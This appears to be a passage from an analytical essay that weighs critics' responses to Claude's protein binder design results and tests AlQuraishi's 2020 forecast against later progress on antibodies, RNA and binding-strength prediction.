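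In a reply titled *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) argues that Claude ran specialist models that designers already use every day, following instructions that perhaps a couple of thousand people in the world could have written. It did not suddenly learn the physics of proteins. Horsman thinks a good laboratory could have got these results a couple of years earlier, but that people without years of training may now be able to run such a project, which he considers new.

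In *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, Wilke (2026) describes wondering how Claude could beat human designers with the same tools. He thinks the answer is ESMFold2, a recent structure-prediction model from the research organisation Biohub that many designers had not yet adopted. Anthropic, not Claude, chose to use ESMFold2, since the prompt told Claude to rank its designs with a score based partly on it. Wilke also relays protein designer Brandon Frenz's estimate that Claude used about 100 times as much computing as the job needs.

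Anthropic's own tests partly support Wilke. Before the experiment, the company checked how well different programs could pick out the 391 real binders among 3,532 older designs. It used average precision, which is 1 if a program ranks all the binders above all the failures. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.55, the faster version of ESMFold2 scored 0.62, and the combination that Claude was told to use scored 0.65. The combination has a real advantage, but it is hard to say whether that could raise the success rate on RBX1 from 4 to 31 percent. To find out, someone would have to repeat the project with AlphaFold 3 or an older program ranking the designs.

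The claim about wasted computing is also plausible but untested. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, with 2.8 times as much computing per target, 37 percent of its designs bound, compared with 27 percent when it worked on the same 13 targets together. The improvement may have come from the extra computing or from concentrating on one target.

The best reply to both critics is that a result can be hard to get even with familiar tools. Several expert teams had reported no binders for TNFα, an inflammatory protein that several approved drugs block, while Opus 4.8 designed 12. For RBX1, Anthropic had the competition's winning protein remade and tested on the same plate as Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound at 3.9 nanomolar and the winner at 45 (lower means tighter binding). Human competitors could use public tools too, and a user who needs a binder doesn't care whether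 the language model or a specialist program did the difficult work.

That is a strong reply to the suggestion that nothing much happened, but it doesn't show that binder design is solved, and Shanehsazzadeh doesn't claim it does. The TNFα binders came from 150 designs and only four distinct backbones, and none of the 60 designs by Mythos Preview worked. Anthropic also didn't give human experts the same tools and budget, so the experiment can't separate Claude's skill from the quality of the prompt and the programs.

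The tests also measured only binding. No laboratory determined the structure of a design bound to its target or checked whether the design changed what the target does. Adaptyv, which has a commercial interest in such projects, says that binding is only the first step towards a drug.

The results support a narrower claim, that a researcher who orders 30 designs from this system for a well-studied protein will usually get at least one that binds. In the three main campaigns, 36 of the 41 lists of 30 designs contained at least one binder. But the confidence scores would be little help in predicting a failure. The designs for MBP, none of which bound, had a median score only slightly below that of the designs for VEGF-A, 60 percent of which bound.

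### Testing the 2020 forecast

In December 2020, AlQuraishi predicted that most of what remained in protein structure prediction was engineering, meaning that competent experts already knew what to do. He set no deadline, so slow progress can't prove him wrong. Better tests are whether later gains came from developing existing methods and whether experts know how to fix the remaining failures.

The forecast was right for ordinary complexes. Accuracy jumped within two years, mostly because groups adapted AlphaFold. In 2024, the leading groups improved on the standard programs by preparing better alignments, modelling parts of chains separately and generating many more models. This work was all engineering in AlQuraishi's sense.

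Antibodies are a harder test. The CASP16 assessors want new methods that go beyond those based on AlphaFold, which suggests they do not regard the remaining work as routine. Yet the most successful group combined AlphaFold with an existing docking method. If that approach also works on a larger set of antibodies, the forecast will look right for antibodies too.

AlQuraishi was less sure about predicting alternative shapes, which he called only possibly an engineering problem. His caution was justified, because six years later no method reliably finds a second shape without a template.

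RNA and binding strength were not on his list, but they test the broader idea that AlphaFold2 showed how to solve the field's other problems. It has not yet done so for RNA. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi themselves asked in 2021 whether the approach would carry over to molecules with fewer known structures. The organisers hope to supplement the limited data by training models on their own most confident predictions, but that could also reinforce their mistakes.

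Binder design looks more like engineering, since a written protocol and public programs were enough for most of the targets. Other researchers have designed proteins that bind MBP, so that task is possible, but Claude failed at it and its scores showed no clear reason why.

Binding strength is the least promising case for the forecast, because predictors did no better even when given the correct structures. The OpenBind project may show whether they lack data. It aims to measure 500,000 complexes of proteins and small molecules in five years, and in August 2026 it released a co-folding model, OpenBind-0, along with the 717 new structures that Colbert describes. If models trained on the larger collection can rank new compounds by how strongly they bind to unfamiliar proteins, the problem was a lack of data, and AlQuraishi's view will apply more widely than the 2024 results suggest. Otherwise,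 researchers will need a new idea beyond those they had in 2020.
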